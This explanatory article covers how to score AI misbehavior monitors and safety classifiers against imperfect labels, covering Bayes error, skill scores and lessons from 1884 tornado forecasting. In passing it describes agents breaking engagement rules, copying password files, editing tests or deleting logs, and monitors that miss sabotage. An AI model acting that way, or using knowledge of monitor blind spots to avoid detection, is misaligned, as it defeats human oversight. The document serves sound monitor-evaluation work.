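# Attainable performance ceilings for AI misbehavior monitors and safety classifiers

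## What a monitor's score is measured against

An AI misbehavior monitor is a system, often a language model, that reads another AI's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags misbehavior. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels single prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. Developers grade both in much the same way, by collecting cases, having people or other models give each one a reference label, and counting how often the system's answer matches that label. Scoring usually treats the reference labels as perfect. But labelers make mistakes, and some cases can't be decided from the information the monitor receives, so the best achievable score is often below 100%. That score is the monitor's ceiling for a given metric, set of inputs and set of labels. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misbehavior monitors, lists the lack of fully verifiable ground truth as a central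 challenge in evaluating them.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) gave AI agents hacking exercises that the agents could complete only by breaking the stated rules of the engagement. A judge model then read the full record of an agent's actions (its trajectory) and decided whether the agent had broken those rules. The judge's verdict matched the majority vote of five human annotators on 91 of the 100 trajectories compared.

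The judge's 91% accuracy is measured against the majority vote of five annotators. The majority marked 74 of the 100 trajectories as violations, so the floor is 74%, the score of a program that flags everything. The ceiling is harder to determine because the annotators were unanimous on only 68 trajectories. The judge matched them on 67 of those. Its other eight errors were on trajectories that it flagged and the majority did not, though one or two annotators did. If the majority was wrong about those eight and right about everything else, the judge's true accuracy is 99%. But the majority could also be wrong on some contested trajectories where the judge agreed with it, in which case the judge's true accuracy could be below 91%.

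### The basic metrics

The judge's 100 verdicts fall into four cells. The *Forecast Verification Glossary* from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, calls them hits (top left), false alarms (top right), misses (bottom left) and correct rejections (bottom right).

| | Majority label: violation | Majority label: in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 74 | 9 |
| Judge clears | 0 | 17 |

Most of the common metrics are ratios of these cells:

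- Accuracy is the share of all cases on which monitor and label match (91/100).
- The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags (74/74, or 100%).
- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the monitor flags (9/26, or 34.6%). Specificity is one minus this, here 65.4%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct (74/83, or 89.2%).
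- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is 74% here if the majority labels are right.
- ROC AUC applies to monitors that give each case a suspicion score. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two labelers after a correction for chance.

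Two labelers who both heavily favor one answer will often agree by coincidence, and kappa corrects for this (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). Its formula is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if both labelers kept their own shares of positive answers but assigned them at random. The judge flagged 83% of trajectories and the majority flagged 74%, so P_e is 0.83 × 0.74 + 0.17 × 0.26, or about 0.66, and kappa is 0.74.

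The forecasters' "false alarm ratio", the share of alarms that were wrong (9/83, about 11%), is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is 34.6%.

Precision and accuracy both change with the base rate of violations, even when the monitor stays the same. Caldwell and colleagues had an expert label a further 100 trajectories, all from runs in which the agent had not submitted the forbidden answer. Violations are rarer in such runs, at about 20% after the sample is reweighted to match the whole pool. The judge's false positive rate was much lower here (9.5%), but its precision fell to 72% because there were many more trajectories without violations to flag by mistake. Its accuracy works out to about 92%, while a program that never flags anything would score about 80%.

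### From accuracy to skill

Weather forecasters dealt with shifting floors long ago, and they have a whole family of named scores for the purpose. The shared idea, as CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, puts it on its verification page, is to measure accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no skill, such as random chance or the long-run average. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, writes the general skill score in a form equivalent to

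$$\text{skill} = \frac{A - A_{\text{ref}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{ref}}}$$

where A is the system's score, A_ref the reference score and A_perfect the score of a system that always knows the outcome. For a monitor graded on accuracy, the natural reference is to give the commoner answer every time. The judge's skill on the first 100 trajectories is then (91 − 74)/(100 − 74), or 65%. On the later sample it is about 61%. So the judge did about equally well on both, which neither the rise in accuracy nor the fall in precision would suggest. Kappa has the same shape, with chance agreement as the reference. So does 2 × AUC − 1, which rescales ROC AUC so that guessing scores zero.

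The weak point is A_perfect. Wheatcroft's complaint is that a forecaster with noisy observations can't know the outcome in advance however good the model is, so the formula suggests room for improvement that may not exist. A more useful version puts the best attainable score in the denominator:

$$\text{attainable skill} = \frac{A - A_{\text{ref}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{ref}}}$$

Sometimes the ceiling can be found by counting. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for AI agents, checks its judge model on 160 trajectories, each labeled safe or unsafe by two annotators. The judge matched 250 of the 320 labels, or 78.1%. But the annotators disagreed on 32 trajectories, where any answer matches exactly one of them. No judge could match more than 288 labels, so the ceiling is 90%. With a coin flip (50%) as the reference, the judge's ordinary skill score,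 measured against a perfect score, is 56%, and its attainable skill score, measured against the ceiling, is 70%. The entire shortfall from the ceiling comes from 19 trajectories on which the judge contradicted both annotators.

Wheatcroft is skeptical even of the improved formula, because nobody knows how well a perfect probabilistic forecast of the weather would score. The denominator is therefore always unknown, and Wheatcroft would rather report the plain difference A − A_ref. Small samples also bias skill scores. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, two forecasting systems are equally good on average, but the expected skill of one over the other, measured by mean squared error, is −2/(N − 2) for N forecasts. With ten forecasts, that is −0.25 instead of the fair value of zero.

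The bias is a good reason to publish the raw score, the floor and the ceiling next to any skill figure. Not knowing the ceiling seems less of a problem for monitors than for weather forecasts. Each day's weather happens only once, but several people can label the same trajectory, or one person can relabel it with more information, and how much the labels vary is evidence about the ceiling.

### The Bayes error

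The theoretical version of the ceiling is a standard quantity in machine learning. Let η (eta) be the probability that a case is positive, given everything the monitor sees about it. If η is above one half, the best answer is "positive", and that answer is wrong with probability 1 − η. If η is below one half, the best answer is "negative", which is wrong with probability η. Either way the smallest possible chance of error on that case is the lesser of η and 1 − η. The average over all cases is the Bayes error:

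$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(\eta,\, 1-\eta)\right]$$

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define it as the lowest expected error that any classifier can reach, and use this identity to compute it without training a classifier at all. (Their method needs the η values, or soft labels, which in practice means something like the share of annotators who called a case positive.)

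Suppose a monitor reads only the list of commands that an agent ran. In half of cases, the list shows the agent copying a password file, and 90% of those cases are misbehavior. In the other half, it shows the agent editing a test, and 30% of those cases are misbehavior, because users often ask for such edits. The most accurate policy is to flag every copied password file and clear every edited test. This policy is wrong in 10% of the password cases and 30% of the test cases, so the Bayes error is 20% and the accuracy ceiling is 80%.

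The base rate in this example is 60%, so flagging everything gives 60% accuracy. A monitor with 75% accuracy has an ordinary skill of (75 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 37.5%. Its attainable skill, which uses the 80% ceiling instead of 100%, is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 75%. The monitor looks mediocre on the ordinary scale even though it has achieved most of the possible improvement over flagging everything.

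The ceiling depends on the metric. The same two cases cap ROC AUC at about 0.81. Flagging everything gives 100% recall, so a ceiling on recall is only meaningful at a fixed false positive rate. The Bayes error weighs a missed sabotage and a false alarm equally. An operator who considers a missed sabotage worse would flag some cases with η well below one half and accept lower accuracy.

### Three limits that get confused

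People use "ceiling" to mean at least three things: the limit set by the monitor's inputs, the limit on measured agreement with faulty labels, and human performance. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) draws a matching distinction between a model's accuracy against the true answers (which nobody observes), its agreement with human labels, and the humans' own accuracy. The paper notes that many earlier benchmarks conflated true accuracy with agreement.

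**The monitor's inputs.** The η in the Bayes error depends on what the monitor sees, so changing the inputs changes the limit. In the example above, suppose the monitor can also read the user's request, and the request always shows whether the agent was allowed to edit the test. The test-editing cases then produce no unavoidable errors, and the Bayes error drops from 20% to 5%. The attainable skill of the monitor with 75% accuracy falls from 75% to 43%, even though its verdicts are the same.

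In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) define the best possible monitor for each of three sets of inputs: the prompt alone, the prompt with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and the prompt with the final output. In their setup, misbehavior is a property of the output, so a monitor that sees the reasoning but not the output has to predict what the model will do, and even the ideal one can be wrong. They prove that adding the reasoning to the prompt never lowers the best attainable accuracy, though it may not raise it. A real monitor is less accurate than the ideal one with the same inputs, and building a better monitor can reduce only that difference.

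Labelers also need to see the same inputs as the monitor. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a mismatch in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The original labels effectively came from full-size images, but a later project asked people to label the same images after shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels. The later labelers were less certain, and the Bayes error computed from their answers was higher than the test error of an existing model, which can't happen with a true lower limit. The same mismatch arises when annotators judge an agent from a summary and the monitor reads the full log.

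**Faulty labels.** Suppose a monitor gives the true answer with probability a, and each yes-or-no label is flipped at random with probability ε (epsilon). Monitor and label match in two situations. Both can be right, with probability a(1 − ε), or both can be wrong, with probability (1 − a)ε. So

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

A perfect monitor (a = 1) has a measured accuracy of 1 − ε, so it scores 90% when 10% of the labels are flipped. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye et al., 2020) proves a more general result for any number of classes. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and the right label is always the most likely one, then no classifier can beat 1 − ε on the noisy distribution, and a perfect classifier attains it.

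The formula can be rewritten as ε + (1 − 2ε)a, which shows that random flips squeeze all scores toward 50%. Here is the two-case example again, with 10% of the labels flipped:

| | Accuracy against the truth | Accuracy against flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 60% | 58% |
| The monitor | 75% | 70% |
| Best possible with these inputs | 80% | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of the truth | 100% | 90% |

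If the monitor is scored against the flipped labels and the ceiling is taken to be 100%, its skill is (70 − 58)/(100 − 58), or 29%. With the correct ceiling of 74%, its skill is (70 − 58)/(74 − 58), or 75%, the same as with the original labels. The noise cancels out of the ratio because it changes the floor, score and ceiling by the same formula.

This assumes that the label flips are unrelated to the monitor's mistakes. A monitor that learned from the same labelers may repeat their errors, and it can then score above 1 − ε even though its true accuracy is lower than its score. In a toy example from Chen and colleagues, a quarter of the labels are wrong. A classifier that exactly fits eight noisy training labels scores 100% against them but only 75% against the true labels. With 32 training labels, the best-fitting classifier scores only 75% against the noisy labels but 100% against the true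 ones.

The limit also depends on which labels the scorer uses, even with the same annotators. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) argues that a ceiling is meaningful only once the scoring protocol is fixed, and the ScopeBench votes support this. A judge that always reproduced the majority verdict would score 100% against the majority. Against one of the five annotators picked at random, it would match on all 68 unanimous trajectories but on only 60% or 80% of the votes in each of the other 32, depending on whether the split was three to two or four to one. That puts the limit between 87% and 94%.

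**Human performance.** Measured human performance depends on who is tested and under what conditions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the "human" error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, to a single annotator who had trained on 500 images. A second annotator, who had trained on 100 images, had an error rate of 12%. In 2015 researchers announced that their model had surpassed human performance, based on the 5.1% figure.

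Human scores on agent misbehavior vary just as much with the question asked. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories, had three graduate students with a background in agent safety classify 50 unsafe trajectories. The students matched the final labels 80% to 88% of the time on what harm resulted, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. These figures are useful for comparison but don't set an upper limit on a monitor's performance, since a monitor may be more careful than any one student. James likewise advises against treating agreement between annotators as a hard ceiling, though others dispute this.

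### What a misplaced ceiling costs

If the assumed ceiling is too high, a team keeps working on errors that no monitor could avoid, which Ushio and colleagues note wastes time, money and energy. A less obvious problem is that, past the true limit, the score can rise only if the monitor learns the quirks of the test labels. Ishida and colleagues suggest treating an error rate below the Bayes error as a sign that a model may have overfitted to the test set.

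A ceiling that is too low excuses failures that someone could fix. It is easy to set the ceiling too high or too low on the same data. Inoshita estimated the share of one emotion classifier's errors that was unavoidable and got results from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. The 38% estimate means that most of the errors could still be fixed. The method that produced 103% must have set the ceiling too low, because that figure implies the classifier has already done better than the best possible.

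Setting the ceiling too low is probably the worse mistake for a safety monitor, because it can lead developers to accept missed misbehavior as unavoidable error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked by hand samples of questions from fifteen older language model benchmarks. The field had largely retired these benchmarks on the view that models had gone about as far as the labels allowed. On most of them, bad labels or bad questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures, but the rest were real, and some followed a pattern that nobody had reported. When asked which of two events came second, several then-leading models named the first one more than 85% of the time. A monitor could similarly miss one kind of sabotage nearly every time while its developers attribute those errors to label noise.

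## The 1884 tornado forecasts and the invention of skill scores

In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which issued the country's weather forecasts at the time, started an experiment in predicting tornadoes. Twice a day until the end of May, Finley marked each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. The results appeared in July, and more than 95% of the forecasts had come true. Within six months, three critics responded with objections and alternative scores. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) shows that forecasters still use these scores, mostly under names that later authors gave them.

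Murphy pools Finley's monthly totals into one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's accuracy was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. But tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right 98.2% of the time. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made this point in a September 1884 reply, which Halbert (2021) transcribes in *Library Series*. Gilbert thought Finley's work showed encouraging progress, but saw a fallacy in treating correct forecasts of a rare event and correct forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. A letter in *Science* the month before, signed only "G", had proposed measuring experts by how much they outperform someone who knows nothing of the subject. Beh (2024),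 in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Gilbert, though nobody has confirmed it.

If the reference in the general skill formula is never forecasting a tornado, Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), which is −44/51, or about −86%. Finley made 95 errors, while someone who never forecast a tornado would have made 51.

The forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings and only 0.9% of the all-clears, so tornadoes were about 33 times as common after a warning. Accuracy barely reflects this because it depends mostly on the 2,680 correct all-clears.

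### Four scores from one table

Write H for hits, F for false alarms, M for misses, C for correct negatives and N for the total. Gilbert's first proposal simply left out the correct negatives:

$$\text{critical success index} = \frac{H}{H+F+M} = \frac{28}{123} = 0.23$$

This is the share of all forecast or observed tornadoes that Finley got right. Quiet days earn nothing, so never forecasting a tornado scores zero. But Gilbert noticed that equally skilled forecasters would score higher on common events than on rare ones, partly because some hits happen by luck. Finley issued 100 warnings and 1.8% of cases had tornadoes, so random warnings would have produced E = 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Gilbert's second score subtracts these from the top and bottom:

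$$\text{Gilbert score} = \frac{H-E}{H+F+M-E} = \frac{26.2}{121.2} = 0.22$$

In November 1884 the philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce offered another:

$$\text{Peirce score} = \frac{H}{H+M} - \frac{F}{F+C} = \frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2{,}752} = 0.52$$

In monitoring terms, this is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Peirce derived it by imagining that an infallible witness answers a share i of the questions and an ignorant one answers the rest, saying "tornado" at random with probability j. The true positive rate is then i + (1 − i)j and the false positive rate is (1 − i)j, so the difference is i. Finley's table matches what a forecaster would produce by knowing the answer 52% of the time and otherwise warning at random in about 5% of cases. Beh points out that medical statisticians know the same formula as Youden's J, from a 1950 paper on diagnosing disease.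 For a monitor that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, it also equals 2 × AUC − 1.

The fourth score carries the name of Heidke, who published it in 1926, but the mathematician Myrick Doolittle had derived it in 1888. It applies the chance correction to accuracy:

$$\text{Heidke score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance accuracy}}{1 - \text{chance accuracy}} = \frac{0.966 - 0.947}{1 - 0.947} = 0.36$$

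Chance accuracy is what Finley would have scored by issuing the same 100 warnings at random. The score equals Cohen's kappa between forecasts and outcomes, and it credits correct forecasts of both "tornado" and "no tornado" beyond what luck would produce. Doolittle thought little of the score and wrote that removing chance from percentages that mix two unlike kinds of forecast "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

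### Why the scores disagree

The Heidke score of 0.36 and the earlier skill of −0.86 apply the same general formula to the same accuracy but use different baselines. The earlier skill compares Finley's 96.6% accuracy with the 98.2% achieved by never warning, while the Heidke score compares it with the 94.7% achieved by issuing 100 warnings at random.

The chance-corrected scores divide the same surplus, 26.2 hits over chance, by different denominators. Peirce's formula is equivalent to dividing it by 50.1, the surplus a perfect forecaster would have had. Gilbert's divides it by itself plus all 95 errors (121.2), and Heidke's divides it by itself plus half the errors (73.7). The Gilbert and Heidke scores therefore always rank forecasters in the same order, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.36 is only a difference of scale.

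Peirce's score differs in substance from the others because it penalizes false alarms much less. Suppose that Finley could have caught one more tornado by issuing some extra false alarms. A single extra false alarm would have cancelled the gain in accuracy. The critical success index, Gilbert and Heidke scores would still have risen with up to four extra false alarms. The Peirce score would have risen with up to 53, because it adds 1/51 for each tornado caught and subtracts only 1/2,752 for each false alarm. Whether the forecasts look poor or fair therefore depends on how much false alarms matter compared with missed tornadoes.

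### Equitability and rare events

A score is equitable if all forecasters without skill get the same expected score, usually zero, whether they guess at random or always give the same answer. CAWCR recommends this as one check on whether a score gives forecasters an incentive to game it. Accuracy is not equitable, since on Finley's data always predicting a tornado scores 1.8% and never predicting one scores 98.2%. The Peirce score, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is equitable. If someone warns at random in a share q of cases, both rates have an expected value of q, so the expected score is zero for any q, including 0 and 1.

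Gilbert's second score, which forecasters now call the "equitable threat score", is not strictly equitable. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) show that random forecasts have a slightly positive expected score in any finite sample, though it falls below 0.01 with more than about 30 cases. The bias is much larger for two newer scores, the odds ratio skill score and the symmetric extreme dependency score. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%, random forecasts average about −0.5 on these, and the bias shrinks to 0.01 only beyond 25,000 cases. A monitor's test set with 20 bad transcripts out of 1,000 has the same size and base rate, so both scores would have this bias.

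For probability forecasts, equitability also conflicts with properness. A score is *proper* if forecasters expect their best result when they report what they really believe. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) recommends proper scores for rating overall performance, but the statisticians Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that no proper score is equitable. Finley's data show why this is reasonable. Under mean squared error, which is a proper score, a constant forecast of 1.8% gets 0.018 and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Neither forecast distinguishes one day from another, but the first deserves a better score because it reflects how rare tornadoes are.

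The Peirce score can be misleading for rare events even though it is equitable. The false positive rate tends to be tiny because its denominator includes all the quiet cases, so the score ends up close to the true positive rate alone, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* points out. Finley's Peirce score was 0.52, and his true positive rate was 0.55. To maximize the Peirce score, a forecaster should have issued a warning whenever the chance of a tornado exceeded the base rate of 1.8%. At that threshold, up to 98% of the warnings could be false.

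A different problem appears when forecasters raise the threshold for what counts as an event, which makes events rarer. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) showed this in *The extreme dependency score*, using 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for a weather station in Scotland. As the rainfall threshold rises, real forecasting systems catch a smaller share of events, and the Peirce, Gilbert and Heidke scores all fall toward zero. Accuracy rises toward 100%, even for random forecasts. Researchers still use the Peirce score for extremes. Pujol, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks*, used it to grade forecasts of events as rare as the top 0.1% and built a training objective from it. Their results held steady across levels of rarity only with objectives that balanced the rare and common classes.

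### The same table for a monitor

Suppose Finley's 2,803 cases were transcripts of an AI agent at work, 51 of them contained misbehavior, and a monitor flagged 100. Reviewers who read the flagged transcripts would find 28 real cases, compared with about two if they read 100 transcripts chosen at random. Most safety teams would probably want this monitor even though it is less accurate than flagging nothing, but they would worry about the 23 cases (45%) it misses.

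Misbehavior can become rarer without becoming any harder to spot, for instance if the same agent gets ten times as much harmless work. If the monitor's true and false positive rates don't change, the scores move like this:

| | 2,752 harmless transcripts | 27,520 harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Critical success index | 0.23 | 0.04 |
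| Gilbert score | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 3.7% |

The Peirce score stays constant because the monitor's ability to tell good transcripts from bad has not changed. The falling scores reflect the reviewers' workload, which has risen from about three false alarms per real case to 26. A developer who reports only the Peirce score leaves out this ratio, which determines whether reading the flags is practical.

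All four scores also depend on accurate tornado reports, and Finley's contemporaries knew the reports were flawed. Finley admitted that the 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. In his 1887 article *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, Hazen added that observers had trouble telling tornadoes from other destructive storms. If ten of Finley's 72 false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported, the critical success index would rise from 0.23 to 0.31 and the Peirce score from 0.52 to 0.60. Unreported tornadoes in districts without a warning would lower both scores.

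Hazen also objected to the district lines, because a tornado five miles outside a warned district counted twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm and as a miss. Hazen rescored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 with partial credit for near misses, and they scored 49%, compared with 15% under Gilbert's first formula. A monitor graded on individual steps of a transcript faces the same double penalty if it flags the step just before the one the annotator marked.

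### Which baseline should a monitor beat?

When misbehavior is rare, the obvious baseline for accuracy is never flagging, and any developer who reports accuracy should report that baseline too. The comparison reveals little about usefulness, since a monitor can find most of the misbehavior and still be less accurate than one that never flags. (Where most test cases are violations, as in the first ScopeBench sample, the equivalent baseline is flagging everything.) The Gilbert and Heidke scores use random flagging at the monitor's own rate as their baseline. This is fairer to a monitor that raises alarms, but it is very easy to beat, because any positive correlation between the flags and the misbehavior is enough.

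Some of Finley's contemporaries wanted a harder test. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that forecasts have value only where they improve on well-known or easily found facts about the local climate. A year later another critic, Nichols, wanted to compare decisions based on official forecasts with decisions based on experience and weather signs. Halbert guesses that a forecast made from Finley's own tornado statistics would have done about as well as Finley's forecasts or slightly better, but found no figures to check this. Stephenson and colleagues included a simple forecast of this kind in their rainfall study, which predicted that the next six hours would be like the last six, and the weather model did better.

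A simple alternative to a monitor is a keyword rule that costs almost nothing to run, such as one that flags every transcript in which the agent deletes a log or edits a test file. Suppose this rule flags 200 of the 2,803 transcripts and catches 26 of the 51 bad ones. Its Peirce score is 26/51 − 174/2,752, or 0.447. The monitor's score of 0.523 means that it covers 52% of the distance from random flagging to perfection, but only (0.523 − 0.447)/(1 − 0.447), or about 14%, of the distance from the keyword rule to perfection.

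The keyword rule seems like the best baseline for deciding whether a monitor is worth using, because it is what a team would plausibly run instead. But there is no standard keyword rule, and a developer can write a weak one and beat it easily, so reports should show the rule and its own four counts next to the result. Never flagging and random flagging leave the developer no such choice, which is a reason to report them as well.

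### Scores and the cost of errors

Several people who followed the Finley dispute doubted that any single score could settle it. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen wrote in 1893 that deriving a score beyond reproach was about as hopeless as putting a number on the worth of a person or a nation. Part of the difficulty, as Nichols had already explained, is that a small chance of a tornado can justify a warning when the same chance of rain would not, because a missed tornado does much more damage. Peirce's 1884 paper included a formula for the average profit per forecast.

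Finley's table makes the point easily. Count each false alarm as one unit of cost, and let a missed tornado cost some multiple of that. The last column below gives Finley's skill against never warning or always warning, whichever is cheaper:

| Cost of a miss | Finley | Never warn | Always warn | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 51 | 2,752 | −86% |
| 5 | 187 | 255 | 2,752 | 27% |
| 20 | 532 | 1,020 | 2,752 | 48% |
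| 54 | 1,314 | 2,754 | 2,752 | 52% |
| 100 | 2,372 | 5,100 | 2,752 | 14% |
| 200 | 4,672 | 10,200 | 2,752 | −70% |

The first row reproduces the skill based on accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The 52% in the fourth row is the Peirce score, so using that score amounts to assuming that a miss is 54 times as bad as a false alarm. Finley's forecasts were worth having if the true ratio was between about 2.6 and 117. Below that range it would be better never to warn, and above it to warn every district every day. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ended the army's program in 1887 because he believed that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

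Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make the modern version of this argument in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They assign a penalty of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss, so that accuracy corresponds to c = 1/2. If a model's probabilities are trustworthy, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to act whenever the probability exceeds c. Few operators know c exactly, but many could name a plausible range, so Flores and colleagues propose averaging the penalty for a model's errors over that range. Few researchers do this. In a survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers.

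The choice can change which model scores best. In the main example, doctors disagree about whether a woman's risk of breast cancer should reach 1.66% or 3% before they offer a preventive drug. One of four models, tuned for a 2% threshold, had the worst mean squared error overall (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), but it had the lowest average loss for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the range in dispute.

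A safety team could find its own range by asking how likely misbehavior must be before a transcript is worth a reviewer's time. If the answer is between 1% and 5%, a miss is between 99 times (at 1%) and 19 times (at 5%) as bad as a false alarm. This works less well if the monitor gives only verdicts or badly calibrated scores, because Flores and colleagues assume that the operator can read a score as a probability. They also assume that each decision is independent of the others, which isn't true for a team that can read exactly 100 transcripts a day. For that case they recommend measures such as the share of real cases among the top 100.

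Clayton and Köppen favored the simpler remedy of publishing the whole table. Anyone with the four counts can work out the row that matches how they weigh misses against false alarms, and a monitor's developer can print the counts in one line.

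## How weather forecasters estimate their own upper limit

A perfect forecast gets an ordinary skill score of 1, so meteorologists had to work out separately how close to 1 a real forecaster could get. For about sixty years they have done this mainly by measuring how fast small errors grow in a weather model, so the estimate depends on the model.

### Error growth and the prediction horizon

Observations never capture the whole atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts with small errors that grow. This growth alone doesn't set a firm limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach. If errors doubled every three days, halving the starting error would always extend the forecast by another three days.

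Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that finer observations can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Errors in small weather features grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger features. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, half a day to spread from 250 km to 500 km, a quarter of a day for the step before that, and so on. However small the features in which the error starts, it reaches the 1,000 km scale within two days, so ever finer observations gain almost nothing. In Lorenz's simplified model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. The limit may disappear if smaller motions have too little energy, that is, if energy falls off too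 steeply as motions get smaller.

To measure the limit, researchers need two atmospheres that start out almost the same, which they can get only from a model. They run the model once, run it again from a slightly different starting state, and measure how long the two runs take to differ as much as the weather on two randomly chosen days. They treat one run as the truth and the other as the forecast. Because the same equations produced both, the forecast has no model error, so the method is called a "perfect model" experiment.

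*Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) estimated this limit using archived forecasts from the European weather center, ECMWF. The center issued forecasts every day for one to ten days ahead, so two forecasts for the same date, made a day apart, were in effect two runs of one model from slightly different starts. The rate at which they diverged over 100 winter days gave an upper bound on predictability. The actual forecast errors gave a lower bound, since forecasters were already doing that well. Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as seven-day forecasts then were. This conclusion has held up well, as the useful range of the center's forecasts later rose from about seven days to about ten.

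The upper bound is less secure. Lorenz fitted the divergence with a simple growth law,

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE(1-E)$$

where E is the error as a share of its maximum and a is the growth rate of small errors. Under this law the ratio E/(1 − E) doubles at a fixed interval, which Lorenz put at 2.4 days. The smallest difference in the data was 25 meters (in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals) and the maximum was about 110, so the ratio starts at 0.29. It has to double 4.9 times before the error reaches 90% of its maximum, which takes 12 days. But a group of models from 1966 had suggested a doubling time of five days, and a more detailed model from 1969 suggested three. With the same starting error, those give 25 and 15 days. The estimated limit would have halved in 16 years because the models changed, while the atmosphere stayed the same. Lorenz saw this coming and described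 a "pessimistic view" in which better models keep pulling the upper bound down.

### The two-week estimate

The best-known modern estimate comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They ran ECMWF's 9 km global model for 20 days from six start dates, three in winter and three in summer, with ten runs per date. The runs' starting conditions differed by about as much as today's observations leave uncertain in one set, and by a tenth of that in the other.

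With realistic starting errors, the runs became about as different from one another as random weather after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days, a gain of at most five days. The fitted growth curve suggests that reducing the errors much further would add only hours or minutes. The first reductions help most, since cutting today's starting error by 20% could add a day and halving it could add two. Smaller weather features became unpredictable sooner, in under three days for those less than 200 km across and in under ten days for those less than 1,000 km across.

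A pair of ten-day runs with a finer US model showed similar error growth, which is some evidence that the result isn't specific to one model. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. Sun (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that their concern about model error doesn't apply to the intrinsic limit, which assumes a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting data. That is true by definition, but the experiment used imperfect models, in which errors may grow at a different rate than in the real atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models could change the estimate. They think two weeks is more likely to be too long than too short, because finer models will probably include more of the small disturbances that make errors grow.

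### Searching for a better starting point

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, instead searched for starting conditions from which a forecast stays accurate. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 start times, one every 12 hours through 2020, and compared each forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error and adjusted the conditions to reduce it. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually extending the window to 14 days. For 61 of the start times, they extended it to 32 days.

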